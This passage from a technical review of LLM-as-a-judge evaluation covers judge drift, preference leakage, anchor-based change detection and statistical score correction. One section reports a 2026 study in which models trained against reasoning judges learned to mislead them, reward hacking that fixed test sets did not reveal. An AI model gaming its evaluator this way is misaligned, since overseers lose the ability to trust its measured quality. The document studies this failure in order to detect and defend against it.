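| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

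They conclude that training the old judges further on newer answers largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. This contradicts their own results, where retraining from scratch was about four points more accurate for all three models. The comparison isn't quite even, because the old judges had one pass through the newer answers and the retrained judges had three. With a different training setting, that single pass made Ministral and Mistral less accurate on newer answers than they were with no update.

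### Are newer answers simply harder to judge?

The study focuses on fine-tuned judges, but it also reports how the same three models did with only a prompt. When the answers came from newer models, the prompted models' accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 30.8% to 27.8%, from 33.8% to 29.1% and from 40.8% to 38.0%. The average loss was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the nine fine-tuned judges, so much of the fine-tuned judges' loss may come from harder answer pairs rather than outdated training. Training can still make up for the difficulty, because eight of the nine retrained judges did better on newer answers than on older ones.

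These prompted models are poor substitutes for a frontier judge, since two of them scored only slightly above chance. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence. They had 15 models, including GPT-4o, check one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each judge saw one answer at a time, without the reference solution, and decided whether the answer was correct.

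Nearly all the judges missed more errors when a stronger model had made them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to mathematics problems but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. The comparison used only questions that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to stronger models failing on harder questions. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. The pattern also held for a much larger judge. It persisted when the researchers varied the prompt, so rewording a template is unlikely to solve the problem.

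A judge like this can greatly exaggerate progress. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right and a newer one gets 60. The judge passes 90% of the older model's right answers and catches 68% of its errors, so it gives that model a score of 61. It passes 95% of the newer model's right answers but catches only 17% of its errors, so it gives that model a score of about 90. The judge therefore reports a gain of about 29 points when the true gain is 10.

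| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 60 |
| Right answers passed | 45 | 57 |
| Wrong answers passed | 16 | 33 |
| Score from the judge | 61 | 90 |
| Judge's accuracy | 79% | 64% |

The real gain is 10 points, but the judge reports 29. A team that validated the judge on the older model would expect it to be right 79% of the time, but it is right 64% of the time on the newer model.

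The error can also go the other way. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers a judge that answers each question itself and marks other models by whether their answers match. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 more. A matches the judge on 95 questions, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B matches on only 85. The judge therefore ranks the worse model first. Real models don't improve this neatly, but the ranking was still badly wrong when Llama 3 70B's answers served as the answer key for ten leading models on a multiple-choice benchmark.

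Prompted judges sometimes do something similar without being told to. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often solved the problem themselves before judging the answer, and that on hard problems, 39.1% of the correct answers they rejected involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much such a judge can save. A team can use a sample of human labels to correct a judge's average score. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the judge makes each label worth at most

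1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. When the judge is right no more often than the model it grades, and at least half the time, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so each label is worth at most two. A team that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one. In their experiments the saving was often smaller, and with pass-or-fail scores it exceeded this limit only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

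The limit applies to labels drawn at random and to tasks where judging is about as hard as answering. Sometimes judging is much easier. For example, checking whether a support reply states the deadline in the returns policy takes less skill than writing a good reply. An older judge may therefore stay useful for longer if it has a narrow criterion and a source document. That would favor templates with specific criteria, but neither study tested this, because both relied mainly on questions with known answers.

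The 2026 evidence on prompted judges points the same way but is limited. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model was 15.5 points less accurate as a judge on questions where it needed a user's feedback to repair a flawed answer than on questions where it could repair the answer by itself. One possible remedy is to have models argue about an answer in front of the weaker judge, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

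On open-ended tasks, criteria drift adds to the problem, because a newer model may make mistakes that nobody had seen when they wrote the rubric.

### When the judge helped to train the model

Developers often train new models on answers written by existing ones. If the "teacher" that wrote those answers, or a related model, later judges the new model, it may reward habits the new model picked up in training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and distinguished three cases, in which the judge and teacher are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. The problem resembles self-preference bias, except that the judge favours the new model's answers rather than its own.

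To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other on two public benchmarks. For each student they calculated

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average covers both teachers in the comparison. If a student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The leakage score is the mean excess of the two students.

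| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs that include Gemini show a large effect, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama shows almost none. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased, because the score compares two judges with each other and can't detect a preference they share.

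A separate, more direct test used human labels and answers from older models trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the answer from the model trained on its output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model's. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias didn't help (the difference was 18.3 points), but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

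The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. For the first pair of teachers with Mistral students, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related versions of the teachers did the judging, and to 2.8% with older versions from the same families. The score was only 5.2% when students were trained on the teachers' choices between answers instead of answers the teachers wrote. It rose steadily with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

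Preference leakage can therefore affect a judge that nobody has changed. If a new model was trained on GPT-4o's answers, a team with a GPT-4o judge may see an improvement that people wouldn't. The team usually can't check, because few developers disclose their training data. Asking the judge doesn't help either, because judges recognised answers from their own students, the models trained on their answers, at about the rate of chance. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. Rewriting the answers' style or formatting to remove those traces roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini.

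### Training a model against its judge

The problem can become much worse when developers use a judge's scores as the reward in training. The model then learns whatever raises the score, which may not be what the judge's designers wanted.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, used those judges to train three small language models, and had the reference judge score the results. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

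With the immediate judges, the models' training scores climbed towards the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell. A team could detect this familiar pattern of reward hacking with a second judge. With the best reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose too. But the researchers read a sample of the answers and found that the model had learned to mislead the judges and that the answers weren't really better. One such model also did very well on part of a public benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge.

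Ordinary validation on a fixed test set did not reveal either failure. The largest immediate judge had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 with the reference judge, and the two reasoning judges had 0.86 and 0.89. Giving the immediate judge a rubric for each question raised its agreement to 0.90 but didn't stop the reward hacking. Several changes to the reference judge's prompt also did not make it detect the misleading answers. A fixed test set contains the kinds of answer that models gave before the training, so high agreement on it is weak evidence that a judge will be accurate on the answers that training produces.

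The experiment used small models and long training runs, and the reference standard was another language model. A team that only compares a few finished models optimizes against its judge far less than training does. But trying many prompts or model versions and keeping the highest scorer is a weaker form of the same optimization. Since even a second judge can be fooled, people also need to read some of the answers.

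## Detecting an unannounced change in the judge

A team that knows when its judge will change can test the new one on anchors first. If the change is unannounced, the team may notice only that the scores have moved. Suppose a shop's chatbot has averaged 0.80 for months and this week averages 0.72. The average alone can't show whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a chatbot that was working well, or blame the judge for a real fault in the chatbot. A judge that becomes more lenient is harder to notice, because the scores may not drop even when the chatbot gets worse.

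### What pinning and logging can do

The simplest precaution is to pin the judge to a fixed model version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights and configuration behind an existing Claude model ID never change, and that each new version gets a new ID. Google, however, switches its "latest" names to a new model with every release, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to the model behind the name `chat-latest` between June and November 2026, so a team that used that name for its judge would have changed judges four times without editing anything.

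A pinned model can still behave differently, because the provider may change the systems that run it. Anthropic says that changes to request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic can cause occasional, minor differences. Faults can have larger effects. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Repairs can also change a judge. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

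Teams can't always pin the decoding settings either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the settings that its October 2026 API version rejects, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature.

Pinning also works only until the provider retires the model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* puts the usual time between a model's release and its deprecation at around a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Rao and Callison-Burch used as a judge in March 2026, had a retirement date of 30 November 2026. Providers sometimes restrict a model to existing users instead, as Google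 did with its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026. A team could then keep its pinned judge, but new users could not run that judge to reproduce the team's scores.

Logging helps a team rule out its own edits. For every verdict, it can store:

- the model name it requested and any fingerprint that the provider returned
- the full prompt, including the template and rubric
- the API version and decoding settings
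- the judge's raw reply, along with the version of the parser that read it

If all of these except the replies match before and after a drop, the team didn't cause it by editing the judging setup. The raw replies also let the team run an old parser on new verdicts, or a new parser on old ones, without paying for more calls. These records are safest outside the provider's tools, because providers can retire them. OpenAI scheduled both its stored prompts and its Evals platform for shutdown on 30 November 2026.

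But a complete log can't reveal a change on the provider's servers, or show whether such a change affected the scores.

### Checking whether the model has changed

Repeatedly sending a model the same short request can reveal changes on the provider's side. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and asked for a single token, the unit of text that a model generates at each step. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over two periods and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In the laboratory, it could detect a single extra training step. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

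The researchers tracked 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download but many teams rent from a hosting company. No provider confirmed a specific change. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

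The method needs log probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints that responded on one large marketplace returned them, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that uses only the generated text. It searches for prompts whose output changes a lot after even a tiny change to the model, then sends those prompts repeatedly.

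Both methods are cheap enough to run all the time, but they detect changes in the model, not in its grading. A server update that doesn't affect grading could still trigger an alert. To find out whether scores have shifted, a team has to run the judge on some outputs and check the scores.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An obvious approach is to have the judge keep rescoring items that people have already labelled. After each new score, the team tests whether the recent gap between the judge's scores and the human labels differs from the original gap, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level.

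A single test of this kind gives a false alarm one time in 20. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Tests on a rolling window share most of their data, so this probability rises more slowly, but it still rises. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tried repeated testing on simulated streams of 1,200 chatbot replies. The tests raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In another set of 60 streams, where the judge did change, 16 alarms came before the change.

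Li's alternative is an e-process, which measures evidence as a gambler's wealth over a series of bets. The gambler starts with one coin and, before each new score arrives, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the game is fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at one coin. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 20 coins is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The team can therefore check after every score without raising the false-alarm rate. If the judge has changed, the odds favour the gambler, whose wealth tends to multiply.

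### How anchors isolate the judge

Li's method applies this idea to an anchor set:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside items with human labels and has the judge score them all.
2. During monitoring, the software picks a random anchor after every few live items, and the current judge scores it again.
3. The software converts the gap between the judge's score and the human score, both from 0 to 1, into a statistic: g = (judge score − human score + 1) / 2
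4. It updates the evidence that the judge has become harsher: new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(q₀ − g))
5. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches a threshold.

Here q₀ is the average of g when monitoring started, and λ is the size of the bet, which the software sets from earlier gaps before reading the new score. A second calculation with the sign reversed tests for leniency, and each criterion has its own pair of calculations.

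The anchors and their labels never change, so a worse chatbot can't affect these gaps. Only a change in the judging setup can.

If the judge agreed with people on average at the start, q₀ is 0.5. If it then becomes harsher by 0.2, g falls to 0.4. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 + (0.5 − 0.4), or 1.1. The software runs ten calculations at once, one for each of two directions on each of five criteria, so it sets each threshold at 10 / 0.05, or 200, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The evidence is 189 after 55 anchors and 208 after 56, so the alarm goes off at the 56th. If the judge scores one anchor for every five live items, that takes about 280 live items.

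Smaller changes take much longer to detect:

| Judge becomes harsher by | Growth in evidence per anchor | Anchors needed | Live items, at one anchor per five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.2 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 | 56 | 280 |
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 109 | 545 |
| 0.05 | 1.025 | 215 | 1,075 |

These figures assume that the gap is the same for every anchor. Real gaps vary, which slows the growth of the evidence. If g alternated between 0.2 and 0.6, its average would still be 0.4, but the evidence would alternately shrink by 10% and grow by 30%, and the alarm would take about 68 anchors. Larger bets speed up detection when the gap is steady but lose more on anchors where the evidence shrinks.

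### Deciding between the judge and the product

A separate e-process monitors the product's scores for a decline. To save money, the software uses a cheap judge to score every item and a stronger judge to score a sample. It then combines the scores with prediction-powered inference, which uses the stronger judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's. The software uses the anchors to monitor the stronger judge.

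If that judge becomes harsher, the product's scores fall too, so both alarms may go off. The product alarm may even come first. Li therefore adds a guard window, a number of items to wait before blaming the product:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | No change |
| The anchor alarm goes off before the product alarm, or within the guard window after it | The judge changed |
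| The product alarm goes off, and the guard window ends without an anchor alarm | The product got worse |

For example, suppose the judge becomes harsher, setting off the product alarm at item 600 and the anchor alarm at item 750. With a guard window of 300 items, the team would correctly conclude that the judge changed, whereas with a window of 50 it would have blamed the product before the anchor alarm went off. A longer window delays the response to real faults, but it doesn't make the anchor alarm more likely to go off by mistake.

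### Results on two judge changes

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot replies with human ratings on five criteria, then repeated the tests with the same settings on 1,498 summaries with four criteria. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li ran each condition 60 times. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300. The false-alarm limit was 10% for each of the two alarms, so the anchor threshold for the chatbot replies was 100 rather than the 200 in the example above.

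In one test, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised the average score on most criteria by 0.02 to 0.07. The table shows how often the anchor alarm detected the change.

| Anchors | How often the judge scored one | Detected, chatbot replies | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 items | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | Every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
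| 200 | Every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

A separate comparison in the paper gives 97% instead of 100% for the best result, possibly because it leaves out alarms before the change. At the same setting, Page–Hinkley, a standard change detector, caught only 8% of the changes on chatbot replies and 40% on summaries.

Li used stored scores to simulate a switch between two models with different names, though the paper calls this a silent version bump. The 60 runs reuse the same change and the same pool of items, so they show how reliably the method detects this change but are much weaker evidence about others.

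The method never attributed this change to the product, partly because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. A harsher judge is a better test. Li created one by telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when two seemed equally suitable. This lowered most average scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on chatbot replies and by 0.10 to 0.23 on summaries. In half of the 120 runs, the product got worse at the same time.

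| Guard window (items) | Attributed to the judge, chatbot replies | Attributed to the judge, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The results on summaries were better because the judge's scores changed more, so the anchor alarm went off sooner (after a median of 205 items, compared with 370). The paper's text reports the last result as 240 of 240, but its table has only 120 runs.

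When nothing changed, the anchor alarm went off in 2 of 60 runs on each dataset, within the 10% limit. When only the product got worse, the method correctly identified the product as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on chatbot replies and 56 of 60 on summaries. In most of the other runs it missed the decline because of a weakness in the product monitor, not the anchors.

Too few anchor scores can produce confident mistakes. In a simulation on chatbot replies, the judge became harsher by 0.25. With 50 anchors, scored every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product alarm went off long before the anchor alarm could. With 200 anchors, scored every five items, it never made this mistake. A team that monitors its product more closely therefore also has to score anchors more often.

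### What the monitoring costs

The full system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item. Roughly 12 percentage points of that went to the cheap judge, 30 to the strong judge's sample and 20 to the anchors. The guard window of 300, which gave the best results, raised the cost on chatbot replies to between 68% and 71%. A cheaper version cost 21% but missed most declines in the product.

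A team that already scores every item with one judge would make 20% more calls if it added an anchor after every five items. At the paper's prices, 1,000 calls to the strong judge cost $1.56, so the human labels, which are not included in these figures, are probably the larger expense. Li used existing ratings, but a team without any would need 1,000 of them to cover 200 anchors on five criteria.

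### When the judge and the product change together

If both alarms go off within the guard window, the verdict is always that the judge changed. Li chose this rule because a changed judge makes the product's scores untrustworthy. But in 53 of the 110 successes on chatbot replies, the product had also got worse, and the rule kept that out of the verdict.

The team then has to check the product separately. Li doesn't test a way to do this, but the team can have the current judge score stored samples of outputs from before and after the alarm, on similar questions. Because the same judge scores both samples, a lower average for the recent outputs suggests a real decline. This works only if the changed judge still scores good outputs higher than bad ones, which the team can check with clearly good and clearly bad anchors.

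The method can also miss some changes in the judge itself:

- **Changes that cancel out.** The anchor alarm responds to a shift in the average, so it could miss a change like Gemma's, where opposite shifts on weak and strong items partly offset each other.
- **Changes on one topic.** The anchors cover all topics together, so a judge that becomes harsher only on questions about refunds may not move the average enough.
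- **Intermittent faults.** If a routing error made a judge harsher by 0.2 on 16% of requests, the average would fall by only 0.03.

A team can reduce these risks by regularly checking whether the anchors' scores are still in their original order, and by looking at each topic separately. Repeating ordinary significance tests for each of these checks would bring back the false alarms, so the checks are better used to choose what a person should read than to trigger automatic alarms.

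### Choosing anchors

In pairwise benchmarks, "anchor" has another meaning, a model whose answers the judge compares with every other model's. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* that the best and worst models make poor anchors of this kind. The strongest of their 22 models, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts revealed little about how the others ranked.

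Human-labelled anchors can also miss a change in the judge if their scores are already at the bottom of the scale when it becomes harsher, or at the top when it becomes more lenient. This may be why Zhang and Yang's anchors understated the shift in GPT-5.5's scores. Most anchors should therefore resemble everyday outputs, including some near the pass mark, with a smaller number of clearly good and bad items to check that the judge can still tell them apart.

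It is less clear how many anchors a team needs, because in Li's test of the version change the judge also scored the larger sets more often. With one anchor every 20 items, the judge scored only 45 anchors after the change, too few to detect a small shift however many different anchors the set contained. In another test, with the set kept at 200 anchors, scoring one every five items instead of every 20 cut the median time to detect the strict prompt on chatbot replies from 830 items to 430. Frequency clearly matters, while a larger set mainly helps to cover more kinds of output.

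The judge has to score anchors exactly as it scores live items, with the same template, parser, API settings and provider. If the anchors run through a separate script, a change that affects only live traffic will go unnoticed. The team's software also mustn't reuse stored verdicts for anchors. And anchors shouldn't double as examples in the judge's prompt, because the judge would have seen the answers.

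### When anchors go stale

Human labels can become outdated. Suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. An anchor that people passed for stating 30 days should now fail. If the judge's prompt includes the new policy, the judge will fail it, and the disagreement with the old label will make the judge look harsher. The team needs to relabel or replace the affected anchors whenever the policy or the rubric changes.

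Li recommends refreshing anchors periodically but leaves open how best to do it. With each refresh, the team has to calculate a new baseline using the current judge. If the judge has already changed without setting off the alarm, the new baseline will include that change and permanently hide it. The team should therefore rescore the whole old set just before replacing it and compare the results with the original scores.

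Even up-to-date anchors can't show whether the judge handles new outputs well. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a judge that stays the same but agrees less with people as users, policies or cases change. Fixed anchors can't detect this drift because they contain none of the new cases. If a new chatbot makes subtler mistakes that the judge misses, the chatbot's scores will rise without triggering the anchor alarm.

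Detecting an unannounced change in the judge requires fresh human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 new outputs every week. The sample covers each of the judge's possible decisions and favours newer catalogue items, where problems are most likely. Several people label each output, so the team can compare how well the judge and the individual raters agree with the majority. This comparison slightly favours the raters, because their own labels help determine the majority.

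Fresh labels and fixed anchors are most informative together:

| Judge's scores on fixed anchors | Judge's agreement with people on new outputs | Likely explanation for a change in the product's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The product has changed |
| Shifted | Stable or lower | The judge has changed, and the product may have too |
| Stable | Lower | The outputs or people's standards have changed in ways that the judge doesn't handle |

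Few teams can label 300 outputs a week. A smaller team could score its anchors continuously, which needs no new labels, and have people label only a sample of new outputs after each product release or policy change.

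## Correcting scores and revising prompts with new human labels

With new human labels, a team can correct the judge's reported score without changing the judge, or revise the judge's prompt to improve individual verdicts. The correction may be enough if the team only tracks its chatbot's pass rate. If it uses the judge to block bad replies, it needs better verdicts, because a corrected pass rate of 60% doesn't show which replies are bad.

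### Correcting a pass rate

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a pass/fail judge. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The outputs it passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones that it missed, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

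true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 replies are good, and the team replaces its judge.

| | Old judge | New judge |
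|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Good replies passed, out of 60 | 54 | 57 |
| Bad replies passed, out of 40 | 8 | 14 |
| Reported pass rate | 62% | 71% |
| Correction | (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 | (0.71 + 0.65 − 1) / 0.60 |
| Corrected pass rate | 60% | 60% |

Without the correction, the chatbot seems to have improved by nine points when only the judge has changed.

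The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad outputs equally often. J also determines how much a judge shrinks real differences in pass rate. If the chatbot's true pass rate rose from 60% to 70%, the old judge's score would rise by seven points, from 62% to 69%.

The same approach works for scales with more than two levels, but it needs many more error rates. A six-level scale has 30, because people's labels define six groups and the judge can misplace outputs from each group in five ways. Lee and colleagues simulated the scoring of 1,000 conference papers by a judge that favoured middle scores. The judge gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction brought the estimate down to 265.

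### Error rates from another task or model

The correction works only if the error rates apply to the outputs being judged. Correcting the new judge's 71% with the old judge's error rates would give 73%, which is further from the true score.

A change of task can have the same effect. Suppose the team measured the old judge's specificity as 0.80 on news summaries, but it is 0.60 on support answers. If the true pass rate for support answers is 60%, the judge passes 70% of them, and the corrected rate is 71%.

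A stream change can be worse. In the earlier example of a judge that missed more of a stronger model's errors, the older model's true score was 50 and the newer one's was 60, but the judge scored them 61 and 90. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on the older model's answers (a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.68) changes the 61 to 50, which is right, but changes the 90 to 100. The correction therefore increases the measured gain from 29 points to 50, when the real gain is 10.

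*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the formula divides any mismatch in the error rates by J, so a weak judge, whose J is low, magnifies the mismatch. The study measured J for two judges as they graded two models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
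| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges did much worse on biology than on mathematics, and in biology they did far worse on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma 3's right biology answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In a simulation with a weak judge and a large difference in J, reusing the rates gave worse results than leaving the scores uncorrected.

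Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval far from zero rules out sharing the rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that they are the same. The check needs labels for every model, so sharing the rates saves much less labeling.

A team can also estimate the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of output, such as short and long answers, and combine the corrected results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a related method that builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of outputs. But using more groups requires more labels.

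### How label noise widens the interval

A corrected score is less certain than it looks, because the team has to estimate the error rates from a limited number of labels. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the 95% margin of error as

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / J

- p is the observed rate on n judged outputs, and t is the corrected rate.
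- q₁ is the sensitivity, estimated from m₁ good outputs.
- q₀ is the specificity, estimated from m₀ bad outputs.

Suppose the new judge scores 1,000 replies, and people label another 200, of which 120 are good. The uncorrected score of 71% has the usual margin of about 3 points, so its interval doesn't contain the true rate of 60%. The corrected result is 60%, with a margin of 9 points. For the old judge, the corrected margin is 8 points.

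Human labeling errors widen the interval further. If labelers mislabel 5% of replies at random, the old judge's sensitivity appears to be 0.88 instead of 0.90, and its specificity 0.75 instead of 0.80. J falls from 0.70 to 0.63, and the margin grows from 8.0 to 9.6 points. The corrected rate also moves to 59%, because the formula can only recover the pass rate that the labelers would report.

Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labels. But in their example, the judge has a specificity of 0.70 and passes 30% of outputs, so the corrected true rate is zero, and the interval is narrower because it can't extend below zero. For the same judge and a true rate of 50%, their formula gives about 640 labels, even with unlimited judge calls.

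A team can reduce this number by choosing which outputs to label. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling 10 good and 10 bad outputs to get a rough idea of the error rates, then dividing the remaining labels so that

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

If 90% of replies are good and the old judge grades them, this puts about 45 of 200 labels on bad replies, compared with about 20 in a random sample.

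The correction was also tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels. It reduced the average bias for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Li's monitoring system uses to combine a cheap judge with a stronger one, can also combine a judge with people. It measures the average gap between them directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity:

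estimate = judge's average on unlabelled outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled outputs

Suppose the old judge passes 62% of 1,000 unlabelled replies. Among 200 labelled replies, people pass 59% and the judge passes 61%. The corrected estimate is 62% + (59% − 61%), or 60%. The formula also works for numerical scores.

With a poor judge, the gap can vary so much that the estimate is less precise than the human labels alone. A tuned version avoids this by controlling how much the judge counts:

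estimate = human average on labelled outputs + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human ones. In this example it is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 59.6%.

The table compares the margins of error for the old judge, assuming a true pass rate of 60%, a random sample of labelled replies and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

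| Human labels | Labels alone | Sensitivity and specificity correction | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 points | ±14.3 points | ±9.8 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±8.0 points | ±5.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±5.3 points | ±2.6 points |

The sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than using the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their information about the pass rate. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 0.85 for the correction to have any advantage. The task also matters, since GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

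Unlike PPI, the older sensitivity and specificity correction can use labels from a sample with a different pass rate. Suppose the 200 labels date from a month when 80% of replies were good. The old judge would have passed 76% of that month's replies, four points too few. PPI would add these four points to this month's 62% and get 66%, while the older correction would still give 60%.

PPI is therefore the better choice when people have labelled a random sample of the current product's outputs. The older correction suits labels from an earlier period, or from a set to which the team deliberately added failures, if the judge's error rates haven't changed.

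### How many labels a judge can save

A better statistical correction can't make a judge replace most human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. As the section on improving models explained, Dorner and colleagues proved that such a judge can at most make each human label worth two. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method gets a more precise estimate from the same data than tuned PPI.

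The limit makes sense because a judge like this makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades, so when it marks an output as wrong, the judge may well be the one that is wrong. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four.

The actual reduction in human labels can be much smaller than the limit. In the running example, the old judge grades about 86% of replies correctly, and the chatbot it grades gets only 60% right. Yet even with unlimited judge calls, each human label is only as informative as about two labels used without the judge. With the new judge, which grades about 83% of replies correctly, each label is as informative as about 1.7.

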